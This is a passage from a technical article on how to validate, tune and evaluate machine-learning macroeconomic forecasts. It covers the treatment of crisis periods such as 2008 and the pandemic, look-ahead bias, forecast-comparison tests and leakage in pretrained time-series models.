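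Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute the failures to the training data, which contained only one recession. Economic activity and housing costs had fallen together in 2008 and 2009, so when activity fell in 2020, most of the models predicted another collapse in housing costs, which did not happen. The version of the macroeconomic forest that succeeded relied on past housing costs rather than on this link. Linear models made a similar mistake for employment, which fell less than output because of government support.

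Hours worked fell and rebounded by unprecedented amounts, so models had to predict values outside the range of their training data. A random forest averages past outcomes, so it can never predict a value below the lowest one in its training data. Gradient boosting, as used in the study, has the same limit. A network with rectified linear nodes can extrapolate linearly beyond the data, and so can a macroeconomic forest, through its linear regressions.

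The paper also lists kernel ridge regression among the methods that can extrapolate. But the similarity measure in its kernel falls to zero as two months become less alike, so the forecast returns toward zero in months very unlike any in the training data. The method can exceed past extremes in some cases, but it cannot follow a trend far beyond them.

Before the pandemic, the network was the most accurate model for hours worked one month ahead. It barely reacted to the shock in 2020, even though it could extrapolate. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that it needed an explicit linear part. Its relative RMSE over 2011 to 2020 was 1.02, against 0.83 to 0.88 for the four macroeconomic forests. The paper also reports these figures as results for 2020 alone, apparently by mistake, so they do not measure performance during the pandemic separately.

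The study used only K-fold validation for the machine-learning models, so it does not show whether K-fold helped or harmed their forecasts in 2020. But its results show that including a past crisis in the validation sample does not guarantee that a network will forecast well in the next one.

### US crises from the 1970s to 2020

With longer US data, a forecaster can repeat the exercise on several crises. *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (Hopp, 2022), a paper from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, tested 12 methods on US GDP growth in three turbulent periods. Hopp trained each method on data from 1947 onward and tuned it on the last part of the training period. Most methods kept the same weights throughout the test, so the LSTM's nowcasts for 2020 used weights trained on data ending in 2015.

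The first validation sample contained the 1969–70 recession, the second the mild recession of 2001, and the third the recession of the financial crisis. The table shows RMSEs relative to a simple autoregressive moving-average model, averaged over nowcasts made at five dates for each quarter. The Bayesian VAR is a vector autoregression with a prior that pulls its coefficients toward simple values.

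| Method | Test 1972–1983 | Test 2005–2010 | Test 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation period | 1966–1971 | 1992–2004 | 2006–2015 |
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Both networks did best in the period whose validation sample contained the most severe crisis. This cannot be credited to the validation sample, because the relative RMSE of ordinary linear regression, which has no settings to tune, also halved between the second and third periods. The training data had also grown, from 100 quarters in the first period to 276 in the third. The benchmark did unusually badly in 2020 because it used only past GDP and predicted a further fall in the third quarter, when output rebounded.

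During the pandemic, the LSTM's nowcasts improved greatly as more data became available within the quarter. Averaged over all quarters in the period, its relative RMSE was 0.74 with the data available in the first month of the quarter (April for a second quarter) and 0.19 with the data available in the second (May). It succeeded by translating a collapse already visible in monthly indicators into an estimate of GDP. Forecasting a crisis several months ahead is a different task, so Hopp's results do not carry over to longer horizons.

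The ranking in the third period also depended on when the test ended. The benchmark was the most accurate of the 12 methods up to the end of 2019, but the least accurate over the whole period.

Another US study suggests that a network can do well in a crisis even if its validation sample contains no severe one. Longo, Riccaboni and Rungi (2021), in *A Neural Network Ensemble Approach for GDP Forecasting*, trained recurrent networks on data from 1970 to early 2005 and tuned them on the last fifth of that period, when the only recession was in 2001. They then forecast GDP growth up to the first quarter of 2020 without retraining the networks.

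One quarter ahead, the LSTM had an RMSE of 2.16, against 2.32 for a factor model whose average growth rate could change over time. The difference was not significant over the whole test (p = 0.30), but it was in the first 25 quarters, which include the financial crisis (p = 0.02). Four quarters ahead, the best network had no significant advantage in either period. The result comes from a single seed, so another seed might have given a different answer.

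Longo and colleagues also averaged the forecasts of the network and the factor model, giving more weight to whichever had the lower squared error. The combination had an RMSE of 2.01 one quarter ahead and 2.33 three quarters ahead, lower than either model alone. This matters for stability because the better network changed with the horizon. Three quarters ahead, the LSTM beat the factor model but a gated recurrent unit did not. However, Longo and colleagues chose which network to combine by its test error, which a forecaster in 2005 could not have known, so the true gain is probably smaller.

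### What to do with the pandemic months

Every forecaster who now tunes a network on recent data has to decide how to treat 2020. The main options are to keep the extreme months, drop them, give them less weight, or use a robust loss, which grows more slowly than the squared error when errors are large. A common robust choice is the Huber loss:

e²/2 if |e| ≤ δ, and δ(|e| − δ/2) otherwise.

The Huber loss treats errors up to the threshold δ like squared errors and larger ones like absolute errors. The table shows the average loss under each option for the earlier example, in which Network A is better in 117 calm months and Network B in three crisis months. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

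| Treatment of the crisis in validation | Network A | Network B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, squared error | 3.48 | 2.78 | B |
| Drop | 1.00 | 1.21 | A |
| Weight of 0.1, squared error | 1.25 | 1.37 | A |
| Absolute error | 1.23 | 1.27 | A |
| Huber loss, δ = 2 | 0.938 | 0.940 | A |
| Huber loss, δ = 3 | 1.13 | 1.08 | B |

The choice changes at a crisis weight of about 0.23 and at a robust-loss threshold of about 2.05. With either method, the forecaster therefore still has to decide how much the crisis should count, by setting the weight or the threshold. That setting cannot sensibly be tuned on the same validation score, because changing it changes what the score measures. The forecaster has to fix it beforehand, according to how much harm large errors would do.

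It makes sense to keep the pandemic months in the validation sample if the forecasts have to work in the next crisis, and to drop them if the pandemic was a one-off event, such as a legal closure of businesses, from which a network can learn little about ordinary recessions. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues mention that Schorfheide and Song excluded the pandemic when estimating a vector autoregression because those observations changed the forecasts substantially. However, dropping these months makes the validation sample calm again, so the tuned network may fail in the way described earlier.

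The forecaster must also decide separately whether to include a crisis in the training sample and in the validation sample. If the pandemic is only in the validation sample, validation shows how the network reacts to a shock it has never seen. If it is only in the training sample, the network learns from the crisis, but the forecaster chooses its settings by their accuracy in ordinary months. The same distinction applies to a robust loss, which changes the network's weights when used in training but only the choice of settings when used in validation.

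Excluding the pandemic can remove far more examples than there are pandemic months. If a network uses 24 months of inputs to predict average growth over the next twelve months, each example covers 36 months. At 39 forecast origins, the inputs or target include at least one of the four months from March to June 2020, so removing every affected example discards more than three years of data. A forecaster can keep some of these examples by treating the extreme inputs as missing and estimating them, but the network then trains on values that were never observed.

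Extreme values also affect the network through the scaling of the predictors. Suppose 239 monthly changes in a series have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the change in one pandemic month is −30. The standard deviation of all 240 is about 2.2. Standardizing with this value makes ordinary movements less than half as large as they would be without the pandemic month, so the network needs weights 2.2 times as large to respond to them equally. A quadratic penalty on those weights is then 4.7 times as large. A penalty strength that worked in 2019 would therefore restrain the network much more in 2021, even if the economy had returned to normal. Scaling by the median and the range of the middle half of the data largely avoids this problem.

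### Should validation resemble a crisis?

The argument for including a crisis in the validation sample is that validation should test a model in the conditions that matter to the forecaster. A central bank can tolerate slightly larger errors in quiet months if it gets a much better forecast when output collapses. The weak recession results of rolling-origin validation in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* also support this argument.

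Whether Network B is worth choosing depends on how often crises occur. If crisis months make up a share q of the future, the expected squared error is

(1 − q) · C + q · D

where C is the mean squared error in calm months and D the mean squared error in crisis months. Network A has C = 1 and D = 100, and Network B has C = 1.21 and D = 64. B is better if q exceeds 0.6 percent, or one month in 172. A three-month crisis every 40 years would be enough. But if B's errors in the next crisis were 9.9 instead of 8, q would have to exceed 9.5 percent. The uncertainty about how well B's advantage will carry over matters far more than the uncertainty about how often crises occur.

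Such an advantage may well not carry over, because crises differ, as Canadian payments show. Direct deposits fell in the financial crisis but rose from April 2020, when the government began paying benefits to people affected by the pandemic. Large transfers between banks also fell in the financial crisis but surged at the start of the pandemic. A network tuned to perform well in 2008 might have treated both increases as signs of growth.

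The other objection is that whoever designs the validation may already know that the test sample contains a crisis. Chapman and Desai chose random sampling because their test sample contained the pandemic. Nobody tuning a model in December 2018 could have had that reason, so the design has a form of look-ahead bias even though every model was trained only on past data. Researchers can avoid this bias by fixing a rule before the test, such as requiring every validation sample to include the two most recent recessions. They should then apply the rule to test periods without a crisis as well, to see how much less accurate it makes the forecasts there.

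Forecasters can adjust their forecasts during a crisis instead of tuning the model for one. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanović used the errors their models had made in the financial crisis to correct their forecasts for the pandemic. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that this correction reduced the forecast errors. The method keeps the model settings that suit normal times, but it assumes that the two crises are similar and that the forecaster recognizes the new one in time.

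### The inflation surge of 2021–2023

The 2021–22 inflation surge shows that a validation sample can contain recessions and still omit the relevant kind of shock. US consumer price inflation stayed below 6 percent from 1991 until late 2021 and peaked at about 9 percent in June 2022. The entire surge occurred during an expansion, by the NBER's dates. Adding 2008 to the validation sample would not have prepared a forecaster any better, because inflation fell sharply in that crisis.

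Paranhos chose her settings using years when annual inflation stayed below 5 percent, and her test ended before the surge, so it does not show how well the networks would have forecast it. K-fold cross-validation on data since 1960 would also score the settings on the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s, but monetary policy and wage setting were different then.

The Hemisphere Neural Network's relative RMSE for inflation rose from 0.94 to 1.14 when the test period was extended from 2019 to 2022. If the forecasts up to 2019 are the same in both figures, its relative RMSE in the last twelve quarters must have been above 1.14. It would have been about 1.31 if the benchmark's squared errors also had the same total in those twelve quarters as in the previous 52. The LSTM version's relative RMSE held steady, so the inflation surge did not make every network less accurate relative to the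 benchmark.

This comparison shows how much a ranking can depend on three unusual years. It cannot isolate the effect of validation, because both versions used mostly fixed settings and those twelve quarters include the pandemic as well as the surge.

### Separate scores for calm and crisis periods

A forecaster can avoid much of the problem by scoring calm and crisis periods separately before combining the scores. In the example, Network A's mean squared errors are 1 in calm periods and 100 in crises, and Network B's are 1.21 and 64. Network A is more accurate in calm periods and Network B in crises, which cannot be seen from their overall scores of 3.48 and 2.78. If the validation sample contains several crises, each should have its own score, because a network that is better in three recessions out of four is a safer choice than one whose average depends on a single large success.

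The definition of a crisis should suit the target. Recession dates are reasonable for unemployment or output, but for inflation the forecaster could separate out the months when prices rose or fell rapidly. Official recession dates are also published late. The NBER announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier, so the most recent months in a validation sample may be mislabeled.

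A crisis score is misleading on its own. A network that always predicts a recession would do very well if the forecaster scored it only in recessions, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Scoring the network in calm periods too would reveal its many false alarms. Similarly, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report results for 2011 to 2019 separately because models with many predictors may help only in turbulent times.

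If one network forecasts better in calm periods and another in crises, the forecaster can set q from a judgment about future crises and calculate the combined score for several plausible values. If the better network depends on which value is used, averaging the two forecasts is a reasonable compromise. When Networks A and B err in the same direction, the average is off by 1.05 in calm months and by 9 in the crisis. Averaging achieves half of B's improvement over A in the crisis error, but its mean squared error in calm months is only 10 percent above A's, compared with 21 percent for B.

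## Judging the final forecast record

A pseudo-out-of-sample exercise produces a record of forecast errors, one for each forecast origin in the test sample. This record is a fair guide to future accuracy only if a forecaster could have made every forecast at the time. Even then, the record can mislead, because a lower average error may come from luck or a few unusual years.

### How later information enters past forecasts

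It is easy to make the mistake of rescaling a series with statistics from the full sample. If a forecaster rescales the US unemployment rate since 1960 to lie between −1 and 1 using data up to 2019, the peak of 10.8 percent in late 1982 becomes 1. If the data run to 2020, the 14.8 percent of April 2020 becomes 1 and the 1982 peak becomes 0.3. A simulated forecast for 2019 that uses this second scale therefore relies on information from a much worse recession that had not yet happened.

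Filling in missing values can have the same effect. In Paranhos's dataset, new orders for consumer goods lack 55 percent of their values and consumer sentiment lacks 21 percent. Paranhos estimated the missing values from the common movements of all the series. If a forecaster estimates those movements on the whole history, a value filled in for 1975 reflects relations between the series from decades later. Paranhos used only in-sample data to rescale the series but doesn't mention doing the same when filling in missing values.

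Seasonal adjustment often uses data from before and after a given month, so the adjusted figure for June 2010 may depend on data from 2011 and 2012. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore used unadjusted series wherever possible.

Data revisions are a larger problem. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites evidence that revisions to the first estimates of GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate. Each new vintage (the dataset as it stood on a given date) also changes figures for earlier months. Publication dates matter too, since some series appear weeks after others. Chi and colleagues leave out this staggered timing.

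Chen and colleagues avoided most revisions through their choice of data. Published UK consumer price figures have not been revised since 1996, and most of the study's 36 macroeconomic predictors are also not revised in practice. They used the first published figures for air-freight prices, but these exist only from March 2010, so earlier months come from the latest vintage.

Look-ahead bias can also come from tuning, even if every model trains only on past data. Chen and colleagues describe a common procedure in which researchers try each setting on the whole evaluation period and keep the one with the lowest average error. The setting used to forecast 2008 then depends partly on forecast errors from 2020.

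Repeated use of one test period has a similar effect across a whole literature. If 20 teams each tested a useless model on independent data at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one found a significant gain would be 64 percent. Teams that use the same US series have correlated results, which lowers this figure, but they also know from earlier papers which methods did well in 2008. A single study can reuse its test period too. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, mention trying a more elaborate recurrent network and another version of their tree model, neither of which forecast better than the versions they kept. Such disclosures help readers judge how many models a team tried before publishing its results.

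### Retuning at every forecast origin

Chen and colleagues forecast monthly UK consumer price inflation 1 to 24 months ahead from about 90,000 individual price quotes a month. For each of 11 product categories, they calculated the share of unchanged prices and the mean and nine deciles of the price changes. Using twelve months of these statistics gave them 1,452 predictors, but they had at most 120 months of training data. They used gradient boosting rather than a neural network, but the tuning problem is the same.

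Each month, the study compared 49 combinations of step size and number of trees, using rolling-origin validation on the latest 48 months for which inflation was already known. It then used the combination with the lowest mean absolute error for the new forecast.

Doing this from scratch would take 49 × 48, or 2,352, training runs for each origin and horizon. Chen and colleagues saved every candidate's forecasts for later use in validation, so each new origin required only 49 runs.

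The choice of settings remains noisy. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a mean absolute error over 48 months has a standard deviation of about 11 percent of its true value. Over all 215 months of the exercise, from January 2007 to November 2024, the standard deviation would be 5 percent. Tuning on all 215 months would therefore give a more stable choice, but it would make the reported accuracy look better than it is. If the 49 candidates were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the measured error of the best-scoring one would be about 4 percent below its true value.

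The main results do not include a comparison with settings tuned on the whole period, so the actual bias in these data is unknown. Chen and colleagues report that other grids changed the mean absolute error by no more than about 1 percent. They also found that choosing the learning rate of their forecast combination method again at each origin, instead of fixing it, changed the error by less than 0.3 percent on average.

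The period affected the results far more than the settings did. The table shows mean absolute errors divided by those of a univariate model. That model uses only past inflation, and Chen and colleagues retuned it in the same way. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the microdata forecast, the univariate forecast and a forecast from the macroeconomic series. Its weights shift toward whichever of the three has recently been most accurate.

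| Months ahead | Microdata, 2015–2019 | Microdata, 2020–2024 | Combined, 2015–2019 | Combined, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 24 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The microdata forecast was less accurate than the univariate one at all 24 horizons before 2020 and more accurate at 23 of them afterward. The combination avoided most of the early losses.

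However, Chen and colleagues chose which forecasts to combine by running statistical tests on all the errors from 2007 to 2024. A forecaster in 2015 could not have known that the microdata would become useful after 2020. The weights limit the advantage of hindsight because they depend only on errors already known at each forecast origin.

### Frozen settings and infrequent retraining

Chi and colleagues, by contrast, froze the settings after validation and retrained only the weights each month, so the test period needed only one training run per month for each target quantile. Their results show whether settings chosen on data up to 1999 continued to work, but not whether a forecaster retuning in 2010 would have chosen different ones.

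A forecaster can answer this question by looking at which settings were chosen at each retuning. If the choice keeps switching between a small and a large network, the validation scores probably cannot distinguish them. If it changes once and stays there, the economy may have changed. The drawback of retuning is that a forecast can shift because the settings changed and not because of new data. A forecaster can separate the two effects by also recording the forecast under the previous settings.

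Paranhos kept the settings fixed and retrained the weights only every four years. With 1,400 starting points for each network type and horizon, a test period of 159 months then requires training 5,600 networks in four rounds, compared with 222,600 if they were retrained monthly. But the weights are up to 47 months out of date, and Paranhos notes that yearly retraining might improve accuracy. Errors may also rise because the economy has changed or only because the weights are old. Plotting the errors against the months since the last retraining would help to distinguish these causes.

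None of these schedules reveals instability across fits unless the forecaster repeats the exercise with different seeds.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The test that Paranhos used to compare single networks with their ensemble comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995). To compare a network with a benchmark, let d(t) be the benchmark's squared error minus the network's. With P test months and an average difference d̄, the statistic is

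DM = d̄ / √(V/P)

V = γ(0) + 2 Σ [1 − k/(K + 1)] γ(k)

where γ(0) is the variance of d, γ(k) is the covariance between values k months apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to K. If the two forecasts are equally accurate and P is large, DM is approximately standard normal. A value above 1.645 is then significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test.

The sum in V allows for correlation between successive months, which is strong when targets overlap. Suppose d averages 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.5 over 60 months. If the months were independent, the statistic would be 2.32. If the correlation is 0.5 between adjacent months and halves with each further month of separation, V triples and the statistic falls to 1.34, which is not significant.

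The test is unreliable with few forecasts. Sixty monthly forecasts of twelve-month growth cover only about five separate years, so V is hard to estimate and the estimate tends to be too low. The test then finds significant differences too often. A common correction, by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, multiplies the statistic by

√{[P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P] / P}.

With 60 forecasts and a twelve-month horizon, the factor is 0.81, which turns a statistic of 2.00 into 1.62.

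Short tests also miss real improvements. Suppose a network's true RMSE is 5 percent below the benchmark's, the errors are independent over time and normal, and the two models' squared errors have a correlation of 0.9. Detecting the improvement with 80 percent probability would take about 260 months of forecasts, or nearly 22 years. An insignificant result from a ten-year test is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

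### When the network contains the benchmark

A network with past inflation among its inputs can almost reproduce an autoregression, so the benchmark is nearly a special case of the network. If the extra flexibility doesn't help, the network's larger estimation error tends to make the Diebold-Mariano statistic negative. The test may therefore miss useful information in the other predictors.

Clark and West (2007) proposed an adjustment that corrects for this estimation error. The adjusted difference for each month is

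f(t) = e_B(t)² − e_M(t)² + [ŷ_B(t) − ŷ_M(t)]²

where B is the benchmark and M the larger model. If the benchmark is correct, the gap between the two forecasts is pure noise and raises M's expected squared error by the square of the gap. Adding the square back makes the expected value of f zero. The expression simplifies to 2e_B(ŷ_M − ŷ_B), so it is positive on average if the larger model tends to move the forecast in the direction of the benchmark's error.

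Suppose the benchmark's mean squared error is 1.00, the network's is 1.02, and the squared gap between their forecasts averages 0.10. The Clark-West test subtracts this gap from the network's error, so the adjusted difference is 0.08 in the network's favor even though its actual error is 2 percent higher. A significant result can therefore show that the predictors contain information, but not that the network forecasts better than the benchmark. The unadjusted errors are the relevant ones for choosing between the two.

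### How the split date can create or erase a gain

The start date of the test sample can also change which forecast looks more accurate. When the UK inflation forecasts are tested from January 2015 to November 2024, the one-month microdata forecast has a mean absolute error about 3 percent higher than the univariate forecast's. If the test of the same forecasts starts in January 2020, the microdata forecast's error is 8 percent lower.

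A researcher who tries several start dates and reports the best result will too often find gains that aren't real. Suppose the two models are equally accurate and the monthly differences between them are independent. A test over the last 240 months has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. If the researcher also tests the last 120 months and reports the better result, the chance rises to about 8 percent. Adding tests over the last 60 and 30 months raises it to about 13 percent.

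Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, showed that searching over sample splits can greatly distort standard tests. False positives are most likely when the test sample is short, while real gains are easier to detect when it is long. But if the test sample starts early, the first forecasts come from models trained on little data.

*Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) addresses a related choice, the length of the training window. Its tests compare the models over a range of window lengths and use critical values that account for trying many lengths. Researchers can apply the same principle informally by plotting the relative RMSE for every reasonable start date. If the network is better only for starts between 2006 and 2008, the financial crisis probably explains the gain.

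### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2010) developed a test for accuracy that changes over time. It calculates a statistic like Diebold and Mariano's for each window of m consecutive months:

F(t) = Σ d(s) / √(mV)

where the sum covers the m months of the window and V comes from the whole test sample. The forecaster plots F over time and compares its highest value with a critical value that allows for the number of windows.

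Paranhos applied the fluctuation test with 48-month windows. A test period of 159 months has 112 such windows, and the one-sided critical value at the 5 percent level is 2.77 instead of 1.645. The average difference within a window therefore has to be about 0.40 times √V to be significant, compared with 0.13 times √V for the average over all 159 months. But if a gain of 0.40 times √V occurs in just one window and the models are otherwise equally accurate, the full-sample statistic is 1.52, which is below 1.645, so the ordinary test would miss a gain that the fluctuation test detects.

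For inflation three months ahead, Paranhos's large LSTM had a relative RMSE of 0.88 over 2006–2019, a significant improvement on the autoregression. The fluctuation test and the plotted forecasts showed that the entire gain came from the financial crisis, when the autoregression did especially badly and the LSTM reacted less to the sudden fall in prices. The 12 percent improvement over the full period therefore didn't reflect a steady advantage.

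The 24-month forecasts showed the opposite pattern, but their average error obscured it. The LSTM's relative RMSE over 1993–2006 was an unremarkable 0.98, although the model was accurate for most of that period. It did badly near the end, when inflation swung widely and the autoregression did well by predicting a stable trend.

A month with a very large error stays in such a plot's 48-month window for four years, so one lucky forecast can make a model look superior for a long period. The monthly differences should therefore appear next to the plot. Paranhos's windows are as long as the interval between retrainings, so every window contains one forecast from weights of each age. Differences between windows are therefore unlikely to reflect only the age of the weights.

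Chen and colleagues designed a test to detect shorter episodes, of unknown length, in which one forecast beats another. It searches every interval of 6 to 12 months at all 24 horizons, a total of 34,776 combinations in 215 months of data, and adjusts the p-value for the search. The microdata forecast beat the univariate one in at least one interval (p = 0.041), but it had no significant advantage across the whole sample at any horizon (p = 0.152). Chen and colleagues included a forecast in the combination if it passed either test at the 5 percent level, so a useless forecast could pass at least one test up to 10 percent of the time.

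### Pretrained forecasting models

A time-series foundation model is a network that its developers have trained on many series from different fields. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes how such a model can do zero-shot forecasting, which means forecasting a new series from its history without further training. The forecaster no longer has to choose a layer size or dropout rate from a few hundred months of data, because the developers made those choices on far larger datasets. Google, for example, trained its TimesFM model, which has 200 million weights, on about 100 billion observations.

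In the August 2026 version of their 2024 paper, Carriero and colleagues tested six families of these models on 120 monthly US series. They compared forecasts made from the end of 1984 onward with those of a first-order autoregression. The table shows the relative RMSE for the median series and the worst series over 1985–2019. Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama are pretrained. The small neural network uses twelve past values of the series it forecasts.

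| Model | Median, 1 month | Worst, 1 month | Median, 12 months | Worst, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Factor model | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Small neural network | 0.99 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Chronos | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Moirai, large version | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| TimesFM | 1.01 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.02 | 7.27 | 1.01 | 2.43 |

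The typical gain over the autoregression is small for every model. Carriero and colleagues conclude that the linear models are more reliable, because pretrained models occasionally produce unreasonable forecasts. Chronos is an exception, since its worst result at each horizon in the table is better than that of either linear model.

They also used pretrained models to forecast the Bayesian VAR's errors and added those forecasts to the VAR's own. With TimesFM, this reduced the worst one-month ratio from 1.48 to 1.15 and the median from 1.01 to 0.98. The twelve-month median barely changed.

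Further training on macroeconomic data, called fine-tuning, brought no significant improvement. The MACROCAST paper describes a similar result by Guerron-Quintana and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned the newer Chronos-2 on a short macroeconomic sample. They found that its forecasts became worse for most variables and horizons, and attributed this to overfitting. Pretraining therefore avoids the problem of a short sample only if the forecaster does not fine-tune the model.

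### Training data that include the test period

A pretrained model's training data may include the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Carriero and colleagues found that the developers of three of the tested models, including Moirai, list many of the test series as training data. A model trained in 2023 can contain information about the 2008 crisis even if the forecaster gives it only data up to 2007. The pretrained models did relatively better in 2020–2022 than before, but their training data included the pandemic.

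*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* points out that training on related series, or on the target's earlier history, is not in itself a leak. Leakage depends on the dates of the training data. A model trained on Canadian unemployment up to 2006 has no unfair advantage in forecasting US unemployment in 2008, but one trained on Canadian data for 2008 might.

MACROCAST is a pretrained model designed to avoid using later outcomes or revised data. Carriero and colleagues first trained it on about ten million artificial series, which took roughly 28 hours on one graphics processor. For each forecast date, they estimated standard econometric models on the data vintage available at the time and resampled blocks of that vintage. This produced 2,100 artificial datasets of 400 months each for fine-tuning. With only a million weights, the model takes nine minutes to fine-tune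 on each vintage.

In a test with real-time data, MACROCAST was more accurate than a first-order autoregression for about 80 percent of combinations of series and horizon, and for 86 percent one month ahead. It also beat Chronos-2 in most direct comparisons. This suggests pretraining can help without leaked outcomes. But the researchers chose the types of artificial series in 2026, when they knew about the financial crisis and the pandemic, so the design could contain some hindsight.

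Testing on data published after training ended is a simpler safeguard. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares forecasts on 101 FRED-MD series for January 2025 to June 2026, all made from the 240 months up to December 2024. TimesFM-3's documented training data end in November 2023. Two other models came out during the test period, so the study also examines the months from November 2025 onward separately.

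AutoARIMA, which automatically selects a classical linear model, was the most accurate method over those last eight months. Its average error was 0.722 times that of a simple reference forecast, compared with 0.857 for TimesFM-3, which beat only the naive benchmarks. TimesFM-3 did badly partly because it projected a few recent movements too far ahead, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates.

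By contrast, three pretrained models, including TimesFM-2.5, had lower overall errors than every statistical and neural baseline on the 97 tasks of GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark. Good results on series from many fields may therefore not carry over to macroeconomic data. But the FRED-MD test is small, with a single forecast origin and many series that move together. It also used the August 2026 vintage, so the models received revised figures for 2024 that forecasters did not have at the time.

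The same problem is harder to check in general language models, because they are trained on news and commentary about past events as well as the data. Instructing a model to use only what people knew in 2008 does not remove later information from its weights. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) therefore introduces LiveMacroEval, a test that collects models' estimates before each official release. Such tests exclude memorized outcomes, but they accumulate evidence slowly. After two years, a monthly indicator yields only 24 forecast errors, and developers may have replaced the model several times by then.

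### What a forecasting paper has to report

Readers can judge a forecast record only if the paper documents how the researchers produced it. A paper should report:

- the first and last month of the training, validation and test samples, and the dates of every retuning and retraining
- the months used to rescale series, fill gaps and adjust for seasonal patterns
- the number of settings tried, including designs that the researchers dropped before the final comparison
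- the number of seeds, the size of the ensemble and the range of errors across single networks
- the accuracy in separate periods, with the dates of those periods and the reason for choosing them
- the data vintage behind each forecast and the vintage used to measure its error
- for a pretrained model, its exact version, its release date and the last date in its training data

Small gaps in this information can matter. For example, Chi and colleagues report that their data end in January 2024 but that their last forecast is for December 2024. Readers cannot tell whether the test includes February to December 2024.

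The most useful addition is a file with every forecast, its origin and the outcome used to score it. Other researchers can then move the split date, leave out a crisis or apply a different test without training any networks.
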